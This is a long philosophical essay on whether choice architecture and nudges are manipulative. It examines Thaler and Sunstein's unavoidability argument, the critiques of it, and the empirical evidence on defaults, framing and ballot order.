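# The argument that choice architecture is unavoidable and therefore not manipulative

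## Choice architecture, nudges and manipulation: the terms and three standard cases

Choice architecture is a way of presenting options, arranged by someone aware of how it will affect what people choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in *Nudge* (2008), where they urged employers, schools and governments to arrange choices so that people end up better off by their own standards while staying free to choose otherwise. Many critics called this manipulation. Thaler and Sunstein replied, in part, that some arrangement will influence people whatever anyone does, so influencing them on purpose adds no wrong. This is the unavoidability argument, which most of the literature calls the inevitability argument. Philosophers still disagree about it, and it now also bears on AI systems, which cannot answer a question without choosing how to word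 the answer.

### Three cases

Carolyn runs food services for a large city school system. Thaler and Sunstein invented her to open their book. She has hundreds of schools, a master's degree in nutrition and a friend, Adam, who has worked with supermarket chains, and one evening the two of them decide to find out whether the display of food changes what children eat. The menus stay the same. Some cafeterias put desserts first in the line, some last, some in a line of their own; some put French fries at eye level and others carrot sticks. The display turns out to matter a good deal (by up to 25 percent for many items, a number as fictional as Carolyn), and she has to decide what to do with this knowledge. Friends and coworkers suggest five policies:

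- arrange the food so that the students come out best off, all things considered
- arrange it at random
- try to get the students to pick what they would choose on their own
- favour whichever suppliers pay the largest bribes
- maximise profit

Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) includes an earlier, unnamed version of the cafeteria director, who has four options, one of which is to make the customers as obese as possible.

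A surgeon explaining the risk of an operation can say that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die. Both sentences report the same fact, but patients who hear the first are more likely to agree to the operation. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery more attractive when the researchers gave the odds of living rather than the odds of dying. Because the choices were hypothetical, the study is only indirect evidence about real consultations.

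In Parmer's (2023) version of the case, from *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, the surgeon has a motive for her choice of wording. She wants to remove a growth from a man's throat, but he will need a feeding tube for a long time afterwards, and she suspects that he will give this too much weight and refuse. So she considers telling him that four out of five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still has it. Either way, she tells him everything about the tube. This version is useful because she can't be accused of withholding information, so any objection must be to her choice of wording.

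An employer that offers a pension plan must decide what happens to staff who never fill in the form. Under an opt-in rule, they receive their whole wage and save nothing. Under an opt-out rule, also called automatic enrolment, they start saving but can leave the plan. Sunstein and Thaler had in mind several American employers where enrolment rose sharply after a switch from opt-in to opt-out. This is the only one of the three cases based on what people did with their own money.

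### What needs a designer and what does not

A choice environment is everything about how options appear to a chooser, whether or not anyone designed it. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) count it as choice architecture only if someone arranged it while aware of how it would affect choices. Thaler and Sunstein don't require this awareness. In *Nudge*, they define a choice architect as anyone responsible for organising the context in which other people decide, and most such people don't realise they are doing it. Examples include a parent who describes schools to a daughter and a person who lays out a ballot.

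Suppose a school caterer puts the desserts next to the till because the fridge socket is there. Thaler and Sunstein would call the caterer a choice architect. On the narrower usage, which reserves "choice architecture" for arrangements made with their effects on choice in mind, the children are responding only to a choice environment. The narrower usage is safer for the argument about manipulation because it separates such arrangements from those whose effects nobody considered.

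A nudge is a feature of presentation that predictably changes choices without removing options or changing incentives much. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food or taxing sweets is not. Thaler and Sunstein's definition mentions only *economic* incentives, and Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that, read literally, it would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge. They prefer a definition by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, which also excludes anything that appreciably increases the time, trouble or social sanctions involved in choosing the alternatives.

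It seems a nudge need not be good for the person it steers, though Thaler and Sunstein sometimes write as if it must be. Ivanković and Moles observe that one stock example, a rule that makes people organ donors unless they object, benefits somebody else. Thaler also signs copies of *Nudge* with an exhortation to nudge for good, which Hansen and Jespersen remark would be odd if no other kind of nudge existed.

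Whether a nudge needs a nudger is more contested. Thaler and Sunstein's definition covers "any aspect" of the choice architecture, a term they use so widely that the fridge socket could produce a nudge. Hansen and Jespersen find this too broad. They argue that people are responsible for what they do intentionally, so "nudge" should cover only intentional attempts to influence a choice. Parmer, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to have planned anything. He defines a nudge as a feature of the environment that makes it possible for someone to decide by a heuristic, a rule of thumb that uses only some of the available considerations, such as taking the first dish that looks good enough. The person *is nudged* when the feature triggers the heuristic, and performs a nudged action when the heuristic produces the choice.

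Parmer also objects that several rival definitions describe nudges as "exploiting" people's biases or deficiencies, so anyone who accepts one has partly agreed that nudging is wrong before hearing any argument. That seems right, and it is a good reason to use "nudge" for the feature itself and "deliberate nudge" when someone put it there on purpose, which preserves Hansen and Jespersen's distinction.

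The cafeteria, the surgeon and the pension plan each turn on a different kind of nudge.

A default is what happens if the chooser does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) point out in their chapter *Choice Architecture* that usually nothing changes in that case. Sometimes an engineer has designed something to change, as with the chainsaw that stops when the user lets go of the handle. An employer picks the pension plan's default, but many defaults are not chosen by anyone.

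A frame is one of several ways of wording the same facts, such as "90% survive" or "10% die". In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman instead used the word for the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and character. A patient who hears "90% survive" may therefore still think about the 10% who die. They compared choosing between options to judging the heights of two mountains. If the mountain that looks taller changes as the viewer moves, something has gone wrong with the viewer's perception, and something has likewise gone wrong if a preference reverses when only the description changes. A frame needs a speaker or writer, but that person may not have designed it, as when a surgeon says whichever sentence comes to mind first.

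An order effect is a change in how often people choose an option, caused by its position in a list or display. In the 2012 chapter's version of the cafeteria example, children take more of the food at the beginning or end of the line than of the food in the middle. A candidate's position on a ballot also affects how often voters choose them, and would do so even if the names were in random order. Parmer describes this effect as small but well documented across whole electorates.

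So of all these terms only choice architecture has a designer built into its meaning.

### Manipulation, and whether it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. His arguments have failed and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm or nag her, sulk, make her feel guilty, exaggerate, or get her to doubt her own judgement. People ordinarily call these tactics manipulation, which is usually first described as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion.

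This definition is too broad. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview neither coerces anyone nor offers much of an argument, but hardly anybody would call that manipulation. Most attempts at a more exact definition fall into three groups.

- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation gets round the target's deliberation, or at least round the part of it that the target is conscious of. In an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, it is hidden influence, of a kind the target could not easily become aware of.
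- **Trickery.** Manipulation leads the target into some faulty state of mind. This may be a false belief, but it may also be guilt that the situation does not warrant, or too much attention to something that matters little. Shakespeare's Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs and groundless suspicion.
- **Pressure.** Manipulation makes refusal costly, though not so costly as to amount to coercion. A doctor who lets a patient see how upset a refusal would make her is applying pressure of this kind.

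Each family of accounts struggles with examples that another handles well. Nagging, for example, is not hidden and need not deceive anyone. Some philosophers therefore accept more than one kind of manipulation, some doubt that a definition is possible, and a few, such as Michael Klenk, explain manipulation by the influencer's carelessness.

Nudges fit some of these families better than others. Pressure hardly applies, since a feature that made refusal burdensome would not be a nudge. Bypassing reason fits best, especially in its hidden-influence version, because the employee knows that the pension form exists but probably not how much his inertia affects the outcome. It is harder to say whether nudges involve trickery. The surgeon's patient believes nothing false, but if the survival wording makes him give the risk of death less attention than it deserves, she has led him into a fault. Parmer's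 surgeon, however, expects her patient to overrate the burdens of treatment, and if she is right, her wording may help him weigh things better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Even if everyone agreed about which cases are manipulation, they would still have to ask whether the manipulation was wrong. People debating nudges often treat these as one question. In another version of Tonya's story, she has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who plays on her feelings to find out where it is. That looks like manipulation, and most people would think it justified. An act can also be wrong for reasons other than manipulation. If Carolyn sells the best shelf to the supplier with the biggest bribe, she does wrong whether or not the shelf manipulates any children.

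An act is *pro tanto* wrong if something about it always counts against it, even when other considerations outweigh that. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, Irving does the right thing on balance, but he would have had a reason to use an honest argument if one had been available. A weaker view holds that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that it lapses entirely in some settings. In football, for example, a feint does not wrong the opponent. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much ordinary tact depends on it. Someone who defends a nudge can therefore mean that it is not manipulation, that it is a harmless kind of manipulation, or that it does some wrong but enough good to make up for it, and each of these defences needs a different argument.

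The ordinary word "manipulate" makes the confusion worse. In the 2012 chapter, Thaler and Sunstein write that the director's experiments "manipulate" the display of food, in the sense in which any experimenter manipulates a variable. Changing the display does not by itself amount to manipulating the children. Hansen and Jespersen nevertheless take passages in *Nudge* as close to an admission that nudging manipulates people's choices.

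### The charge

Critics who call nudges manipulative mean that nudges work on weaknesses in people's thinking without people noticing. Hausman and Welch include the weaknesses in their account of what a nudge is, saying that flaws in individual decision-making call for nudges, which "work by making use of those flaws". The philosopher Luc Bovens made the point about people not noticing, writing that the mechanisms "work best in the dark". Choosing a presentation because it works through an error or habit of mind, rather than through the merits of the options, exploits a bias.

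The charge of manipulation does not apply to every nudge. A calorie label gives people a fact they can weigh, so it is hard to argue that it exploits a weakness, even though someone had to decide to print calories rather than, say, flavour notes.

Even where the charge of manipulation seems to apply, both halves of it need some care. Carolyn's pupils can see the carrots, but they are unlikely to notice that they took them partly because of how the shelf was arranged. And some of the habits in question may not be weaknesses. Parmer argues that many heuristics are good rules to reason with, such as doing nothing when you lack the information to make an informed decision. An employee who leaves the pension plan's default alone for that reason may be reasoning sensibly.

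This is harder to say of the surgeon's patient, because by Tversky and Kahneman's standard a sound preference would not change between two descriptions of the same odds. Hansen (2013) therefore calls the doctor the classic example of manipulation that its target cannot see. The patient hears a true sentence and agrees to the operation, without knowing that a different but equally true sentence might have led him to refuse.

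## The argument from unavoidability, and what exactly cannot be avoided

Thaler and Sunstein first used the argument to answer critics of paternalism, which is roughly influencing people for their own good. Many economists and lawyers thought planners should avoid paternalism entirely, so in 2003 Thaler and Sunstein published a short paper for economists and a long one for lawyers. The same reasoning later became a standard reply to the charge of manipulation, though it doesn't fit that charge quite as well.

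In their short paper *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) trace opposition to paternalism to a false assumption and two misconceptions. The assumption is that people always choose what is best for them. The misconceptions are that paternalism always involves coercion and that there are "viable alternatives to paternalism". They say that somebody often has to make a choice that will affect what other people choose. A cafeteria director, for example, must put the food in some order. In this paper, she can do what she thinks best for her customers, choose at random, or try to make them obese. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would recommend either of the last two.

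Their pension example illustrates the point better. An employer needs some rule for staff who never return the form, and no law of nature sets their savings at zero, even if opt-in feels like leaving people alone. Opt-in and automatic enrolment both alter what employees do, so Thaler and Sunstein conclude that neither is objectionable meddling any more than the other. They add that when paternalism seems absent, this is usually because the starting point looks so natural that nobody notices its effects. They call the anti-paternalist position "incoherent", at least "in an important respect".

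Anti-paternalism is incoherent only if anti-paternalists are asking for something impossible, which depends on what "paternalism" means. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if somebody selects it with the *goal* of influencing people's choices so as to make them better off. Two pages later they write that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable", but a policy can affect choices without being selected for that goal. A cafeteria director who arranges the food at random affects what people eat without trying to improve anyone's diet. She isn't a paternalist by their definition, so an opponent of paternalism can consistently ask her to arrange the food at random.

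The long paper extends the reasoning to law. Sunstein and Thaler point out that employment law has to presume something when a contract leaves a term unspecified, for instance that the employer may dismiss a worker at will, or only for cause. They also quote an older article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who observe that when the victim of a car accident has to bear the loss, it is because the state has decided not to hold the driver liable, not because God ordained it. Governments therefore cannot avoid providing starting points, and in a draft from April 2003 Sunstein and Thaler call the antipaternalist position "a literal nonstarter".

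In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein keep the pun on "nonstarter" but apply it to the "antinudge position", and the first misconception becomes "that it is possible to avoid influencing people's choices". Jamie Kelly (2013) notes in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that they have dropped the explicit claim that paternalism is inevitable. The claim that influence is unavoidable is much easier to defend. They support it by comparing choice architecture with the architecture of buildings. An architect asked to design a building with 120 offices and eight classrooms must also put the bathrooms somewhere, and their position will affect which colleagues run into each other, so no design is neutral in that sense.

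Thaler and Sunstein allow that some of this influence may be unintended. For example, staff may save more if they are paid every two weeks instead of every month, because two months of the year then bring three pay cheques, and this may surprise their employer. Thaler and Sunstein also accept that institutions can aim for a kind of neutrality, by choosing at random or by working out what most people want. They object that these forms of neutrality are unattractive in some contexts, not that they are impossible.

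In *Libertarian Paternalism*, a class that shares its main title with the 2003 paper, Thaler (2008) put the point more bluntly. He told the audience that nobody can avoid meddling, and added, "let's meddle in a good way". Meddling is normally something people do on purpose and ought not to do. The 2003 paper held that neither pension rule was more objectionable as meddling than the other, but by 2008 Thaler was treating every arrangement as meddling and asking only which kind to choose.

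Sunstein later applies the vocabulary of nudging even more broadly. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein (2015) writes that nature nudges, as do the weather, customs, traditions, spontaneous orders and invisible hands. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), a summary for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, he adds that choice architecture is unavoidable even for dogs, cats and mice, and that governments nudge whether they want to or not. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) gives more everyday examples, such as television channels, which do better with low numbers even though changing channels takes almost no effort. He acknowledges that some people who distrust officials are reassured by the thought that many default rules grew out of custom. He replies that it would be extravagant to think most of them did, and that those that did still nudge the people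 who live under them.

Nudges are certainly unavoidable if rain counts as one. On the narrower usage, however, choice architecture requires someone aware of its effects, so the weather creates only a choice environment. Sunstein's examples are good evidence that something would influence people's choices even if nobody planned anything. They are much weaker evidence about planners, whom critics of nudging had in mind.

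### The argument in steps

As a reply to the charge of manipulation, the argument needs four premises.

- **P1.** Anyone who offers people a choice must use some arrangement of the options.
- **P2.** Every available arrangement steers choices.
- **P3.** What cannot be avoided wrongs no one.
- **P4.** Choosing the arrangement deliberately adds no wrong to steering that would have happened anyway.
- **Conclusion.** Deliberate design is not wrongful manipulation.

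P1 and P2 together imply that some steering is unavoidable, and according to P3, this steering wrongs nobody. P4 is needed because Carolyn steers on purpose. Without it, the argument would show that the caterer who put the desserts beside the fridge socket wronged nobody, but it would not apply to Carolyn.

Thaler and Sunstein openly assert P1 and P2, but only for "many situations". P2 probably needs that qualification more than P1 does. In the long paper, Sunstein and Thaler concede that no way of framing the choice is likely to get most people to save 99 percent of their income. Someone who came in for a cheeseburger may buy one wherever the salad is. How much an arrangement affects people's choices is an empirical question, and the effect can be large. At one company they cite, initial enrolment in the pension plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when it became automatic.

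P3 and P4 are harder to find in the texts. The best support for P3 is a remark by Sunstein about defaults. He says that often the only realistic choice is between opt-in and opt-out, and that it then makes little sense to object that both violate autonomy. He seems right, because an objection that applies equally to every option gives nobody a reason to choose one over another. But his point is somewhat weaker than P3, because two options could both wrong someone.

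The nearest thing to a defence of P4 is the 2003 remark that neither pension rule is worse meddling than the other, since both alter choices. The remark answers a critic who objects to employers altering choices at all. But suppose one employer inherited opt-in from a predecessor and never thought about it, while another introduced opt-out because she knew that most of her staff would be too lazy to leave. A critic who objects to the *use* of people's laziness will see a difference between them, even if both rules have effects. According to P4, that difference is not morally important. The argument depends most on P4, which is also the premise that Thaler and Sunstein defend least.

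The conclusion is fairly modest. It answers one objection to deliberate design, but a designer may still be open to others. For example, P1 to P4 would not excuse Carolyn if she took the bribes.

### Arranging things for people's welfare is a further claim

Thaler and Sunstein usually go on from this conclusion to advise that planners, since they must pick something, should pick what makes people better off. In their short 2003 paper, they say that anyone who accepts that such decisions are inevitable can drop "the less interesting question of whether to be paternalistic or not" and compare paternalistic options. The philosopher Kalle Grill, whom Ivanković and Moles quote, thinks inevitability is arguably Thaler and Sunstein's most important argument for nudging.

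The advice neither follows from P1 to P4 nor depends on them. A cafeteria owner could accept all four premises and arrange the food to maximise profit. A parent might reject P4, believing that steering children without their noticing wrongs them slightly, and still want Carolyn to put the fruit first because the children's health matters more. Ivanković and Moles expect opponents to call the welfare conclusion question-begging, since the fact that contexts influence people doesn't support promoting welfare or any other goal.

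Thaler and Sunstein support it mostly by elimination. They argue that a random order would leave some children with worse diets, that aiming for obesity would be monstrous, and that taking bribes would be corrupt, so the director should do what is best for the students. This reasoning depends on the list of alternatives being complete. The three options in the short paper omit profit, which is presumably the aim of most real cafeterias. *Nudge* includes it, and Thaler and Sunstein grant there that it has some appeal. But they doubt that Carolyn should pursue it at the expense of the children's health, "especially since she works for the school district". That reason is sensible for a school district but doesn't apply to a sandwich shop.

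When a planner cannot directly measure what makes people better off, Thaler and Sunstein suggest proxies. One is to pick what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, though Thaler and Sunstein see that this may be circular, since the majority's preference may itself depend on the starting point. Another is to pick the rule that the fewest people opt out of. Few employees leave a pension plan after automatic enrolment, while many join when they have to opt in, and Thaler and Sunstein take this as a reason to think that automatic enrolment suits more of them. By their own account of inertia, the low opt-out rate is weak evidence, because inertia would keep people in the plan whether it suited them or not. The opt-in rate is better evidence, because those employees had to fill in a form to join.

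### What Carolyn can and cannot avoid

Ivanković and Moles object that Thaler and Sunstein speak almost interchangeably of the inevitability of nudging, paternalism and choice architecture. They distinguish these three claims from the simpler claim that choice environments influence people, and test each claim against the cafeteria example.

Carolyn cannot avoid **influence from the environment**. As long as she serves food, it has to be somewhere, and its position will affect what some children take. Ivanković and Moles call this true "but trivially so", because opponents of nudging accept it too. Kelly, a critic, thinks the evidence is sufficient to show that public policy always has some influence of this kind. So if the argument needed only P1 and P2, there would be little to dispute.

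Whether choice architecture can be avoided depends on how it is defined. On Thaler and Sunstein's wide usage, Carolyn was a choice architect before she knew anything about how shelf placement affects choices, and she will remain one however she arranges the food. This makes choice architecture about as unavoidable as influence, but only because the term applies regardless of what the architect knows. On the narrower usage, many cafeterias have no choice architecture, and Carolyn's own schools may well have had none until her evening with Adam. She could have skipped the experiments and kept arranging the food by habit or according to where the sockets were.

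Her position is harder after the experiments, because she knows the effects of putting the carrots at eye level and of leaving them on the bottom shelf, and she still has to put them somewhere. Ivanković and Moles base their own defence of choice architecture on this predicament, which arises only for a designer who can predict the effects of every arrangement open to her. The defence therefore doesn't apply to someone who knows the effect of only one arrangement and wants to try it.

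**Nudging.** Ivanković and Moles read Thaler and Sunstein as requiring a nudge to be easy to resist and to make people better off by their own judgment. On that reading, Carolyn can avoid nudging people by aiming at something other than their welfare, such as profit. Even if the second requirement is dropped, as the case of organ donation suggests it should be, they argue that she can still avoid nudging by moving the desserts to another location, so that getting one takes real effort and the influence is no longer easy to resist.

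I&M's example is less decisive than it looks.

The short 2003 paper already contains the separate dessert counter, which Thaler and Sunstein accept there provided it is not hard to find. Carolyn would have to put it a long way off. Even then, the soup and the salad would still be in some order, and that order would be a nudge in the sense that requires no designer. Nudges of that sort are close to unavoidable, as Kelly also accepts. But Carolyn can avoid *deliberate* nudging, such as putting the carrots at eye level to get children to eat them. Sunstein writes that a government nudges even if it doesn't want to. He is right about the features of its forms and offices, but it doesn't follow that the government is trying to get anyone to do anything.

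Paternalism is the easiest of all for Carolyn to avoid. Three of the five policies her friends suggest (random order, taking bribes and maximising profit) have nothing to do with making the children better off. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff makes the same point about the state in a passage that Ivanković and Moles quote. He argues that a government does not design choices paternalistically if it has decided that it should not use their design to improve people's welfare. It still influences its citizens, but without aiming to benefit them. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this matters because a government that declines to nudge also avoids a morally suspect relationship with its citizens.

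An employer might try to avoid setting a default by requiring every employee to choose. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this too has a paternalistic element, since many people would rather not have to choose. But an employer might require a choice simply to keep the paperwork in order. By Thaler and Sunstein's own definition, that would not be paternalism, even if employees disliked it.

### Why the evidence cannot choose the goal

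On Kelly's more charitable reading, Thaler and Sunstein may mean that once a planner rules out the options no decent person would choose, only paternalistic ones remain. Paternalism would then be unavoidable for anyone with good intentions, even if a corrupt official could easily avoid it.

Kelly argues that this is false as well. A planner who can frame a decision in several ways, and knows how each frame will affect the result, must rank the frames by some standard to choose one. She can learn from research on framing which frame will move more people, and in which direction, but not whether to rank the frames by what they do for the choosers, for everybody, or for the worst off.

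In Kelly's version of the cafeteria, which is in Ohio, the director can put one of two dishes at the front of the line, either Californian greens with Chilean sea bass or farm-fresh egg salad. The director believes that a diet low in saturated fat is good for her customers and that transporting food from far away is bad for the environment. Kelly stipulates that the environmental benefit outweighs the benefit to the customers' health. The director will put the sea bass in front if she cares most about her customers, and the egg salad if she cares about people in general. She means well either way and relies on the same findings about how placement affects what people choose, but only putting the sea bass in front is paternalistic.

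The other example is a referendum on property tax. A legislator can ask voters to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year" or to maintain the same 2 percent rate of increase as in previous years. The proposals are equivalent, but the second will probably win more votes because it sounds like no change. She thinks lower taxes would be better for the voters, but higher taxes would help the poorest citizens, who tend not to vote. A paternalist would use the first wording, while a follower of John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives special weight to the worst off, would use the second. This case is more uncomfortable than the egg salad example because a legislator who words a ballot to get the result she wants looks manipulative whichever result that is, even if she chose it by the right standard.

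Kelly also finds that some of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite nudges aren't paternalistic. At Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, the authorities etched a fly into each urinal to give men something to aim at, and by the airport's account spillage fell by 80 percent. This helps the cleaners but does little for the men being nudged. That would hardly embarrass Thaler and Sunstein. Their long 2003 paper uses the term "libertarian benevolence" for using defaults and frames to help vulnerable third parties, and in it they imagine a scheme called Give More Tomorrow, in which workers pledge part of their future pay rises to charity. But if they had a respectable non-paternalist goal in mind all along, it is hard to see why they thought paternalism had no viable alternatives.

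Kelly then tries to supply the missing argument, suggesting that people with power over others' choices may owe them a duty of care, as a trustee does. A utilitarian would reply that this power should serve everyone's welfare, not only the choosers', and a Rawlsian that it should serve justice. This dispute is moral, and further experiments on framing will not settle it. Kelly accepts that paternalism is sometimes appropriate, and objects only to the claim that psychological research has shown it to be the right goal.

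This seems correct, with one qualification. The evidence does count against the standard of giving people whatever they already wanted. If what the children pick depends on how the food is arranged, they may have no earlier preference for Carolyn to follow. Thaler and Sunstein make this point against the suggestion that she should aim for what the children would choose "on their own". The choosers' welfare, everyone's welfare, justice and profit all remain as possible standards. Kelly's argument also does not affect P1 to P4, because a planner who has decided to promote the egg salad still has to say whether she manipulated anyone into eating it.

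### What Sunstein concedes

Sunstein holds that although choice architecture is unavoidable, it is reasonable to object to particular nudges, and pointless only to object to choice architecture or nudging *as such*. Some nudges have illicit ends. His example in Verfassungsblog is a rule that counts voters as supporting the incumbent leader unless they indicate otherwise. Any electoral system needs some rule for people who stay silent, and voters could opt out of this one, yet he thinks democracy's own morality gives good reason to question it. He also says that a government must justify its nudges, and that leaving people free to choose does not entitle officials to do as they like.

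Sunstein makes a more important concession about nudges with good ends. He writes that there is "ample room for ethical objections" to well-motivated but manipulative interventions, certainly where people have not consented to them. Such nudges can undermine autonomy and dignity. He thinks manipulation has a core and a periphery, and that some interventions fall in the core, some in the periphery, and some in neither.

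Sunstein doesn't think most nudges are like this. He rejects the idea that nudges basically take advantage of people's biases. A reminder responds to inattention without exploiting it, he says, and a GPS is useful even to people with no biases. He expects convincing objections to be rare when the ends are legitimate and the nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny.

But Sunstein takes seriously the public's discomfort with some defaults. He discusses a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which Hagman and colleagues found majority support in both countries for most of the eight nudges they described. Two lacked majority support among Americans: presumed consent to organ donation (42.9 percent) and a climate fee added to air fares unless the traveller declines it (45.7 percent). Sunstein suspects that the respondents thought choice architects should not use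 people's inertia or inattention against them, at least where the outcome might trouble them morally or cost them money, and he calls the lesson "a significant one".

That lesson is hard to combine with P4. An airline's booking page has to treat the traveller who ignores the climate fee in some way, so some default may be unavoidable there. People who dislike the opt-out version can accept this and still object to the means the airline would use to get the money. If Sunstein is right that a well-meant default can be manipulative, then choosing an arrangement deliberately sometimes does add a wrong, and P4 is false as a general premise. His own position survives, because he claims only that the existence of choice architecture is no objection to it. But that claim does not clear the employer who chose opt-out because she was counting on her staff never to read the form.

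## How much defaults, order and wording change choices

The best evidence for P2, the premise that every available arrangement steers choices, comes from pensions. Even there, defaults affect whether people join a plan much more than how much they end up saving.

### Pension enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k), a type of workplace pension plan, on 1 April 1998. Employees hired from then on joined the plan unless they declined, and those who did nothing paid in 3% of their wage. People who had started work in the previous twelve months also became eligible that day, but they still had to sign up. The investment options and the rules for employer contributions were the same for both groups.

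In June 1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were in the 401(k) plan, against 49% of the group that had to sign up. Thaler and Sunstein quote these figures as a jump in initial enrolment. But the second group had worked there about a year longer, and people tend to join a plan as time passes. When Madrian and Shea compared the groups after the same 3 to 15 months in the job, the rates were 86% and 37%. Automatic enrolment made the most difference among groups that rarely signed up on their own. Across pay bands, the lowest participation rate rose from 13% to 80%, and the highest from 68% to 95%.

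The default also held some people's saving down. About three quarters of the automatically enrolled participants stayed at 3% of pay, a rate that only around a tenth of other participants chose. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and picked a different rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Because participation more than doubled, the average across all employees still rose, but only from about 2.7% to 3.8% (calculated by multiplying the average contribution among participants by the participation rate).

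The gap in participation also narrows over time. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers who started before their employer introduced automatic enrolment. About 55% had joined the plan by their second month and 80% by their twentieth.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the long-run effect of automatic saving policies. It covers nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compares 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research did, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the paper's long-run estimate is 0.6%.

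The drop has several causes. Employees who had to sign up later raised their contributions and caught up. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Employees also accepted the yearly increases less often than researchers had believed. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but in a larger set of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third. They acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample. But Choi and Laibson helped produce the early findings, so they seem unlikely to have been biased toward a small estimate.

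New debt may also offset some of the extra saving. *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports a British analysis in which unsecured borrowing offset about 20% of the gain. Oregon requires employers without a pension plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts (IRAs). Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues (2026) estimate that this raised ownership of such accounts by 2.7 percentage points, or 12.7%, and *How Do State “Auto-IRA” Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?* also links the policy to higher credit card debt. Oregon's policy doesn't isolate the effect of a default, though, because it also gave many workers access to a workplace account for the first time.

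None of this refutes P2 for pensions, because an employer who switches the default will still change who is in the plan next year. But the employees who had to sign up caught up a good deal once they had time and a reason to act, so the default affected their retirement less than it affected their first payslips.

### Organ donation, medical odds and ballots

The other famous default concerns organ donation. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, where the difference was larger. Under Germany's opt-in rule, 12% of people had consented, while under Austria's opt-out rule, 99.98% of the population was counted as consenting.

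The Austrian figure includes everyone who never thought about donating, so it is a poor measure of what people chose. It is also a poor guide to the number of transplants, which depends on hospitals and usually on relatives too. The default changes the register a great deal but may change little else. In 2024, Dallacker and colleagues looked at five countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out and found no increase in donations from people who had died.

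The standard example of a wording effect remains the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues. In the survival version, people read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation treatment and 22 are alive after five years. The mortality version gave the same odds as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18% of respondents preferred radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. The lower immediate risk of radiation apparently impresses people more when it is described as a fall from ten deaths to none than as a rise from 90 survivors to 100.

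The effect of wording has survived replication, at a smaller size. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected result. Of those who read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those who read that 400 would die. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and found an effect roughly half as large, which is still big. But respondents had nothing at stake, and a patient considering surgery, who can question the surgeon, ask a relative and sleep on it, may be harder to sway.

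The order of names on a ballot can affect real votes. California draws a random alphabet to order the candidates for statewide offices and then rotates the order between districts, which amounts to an experiment. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used it in 2008 to study elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. In nonpartisan races, the gain was about three points. In general elections, Ho and Imai detected no effect on major-party candidates, presumably because most voters were choosing by party.

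The last result is a counterexample to P2 if P2 is taken literally. Some name has to come first, but the order has no detectable effect on the vote for those candidates.

### The dispute over the average nudge

The best-known examples are famous partly because their effects were large, so less famous studies matter too. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and reported an average of d = 0.43, or a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average of published results will be too high if researchers and journals mostly publish successes, a problem known as publication bias.

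*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data using two kinds of correction together. One estimates how likely a study is to be published given its result, and the other adjusts for the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report bigger effects. The average effect fell to 0.04.

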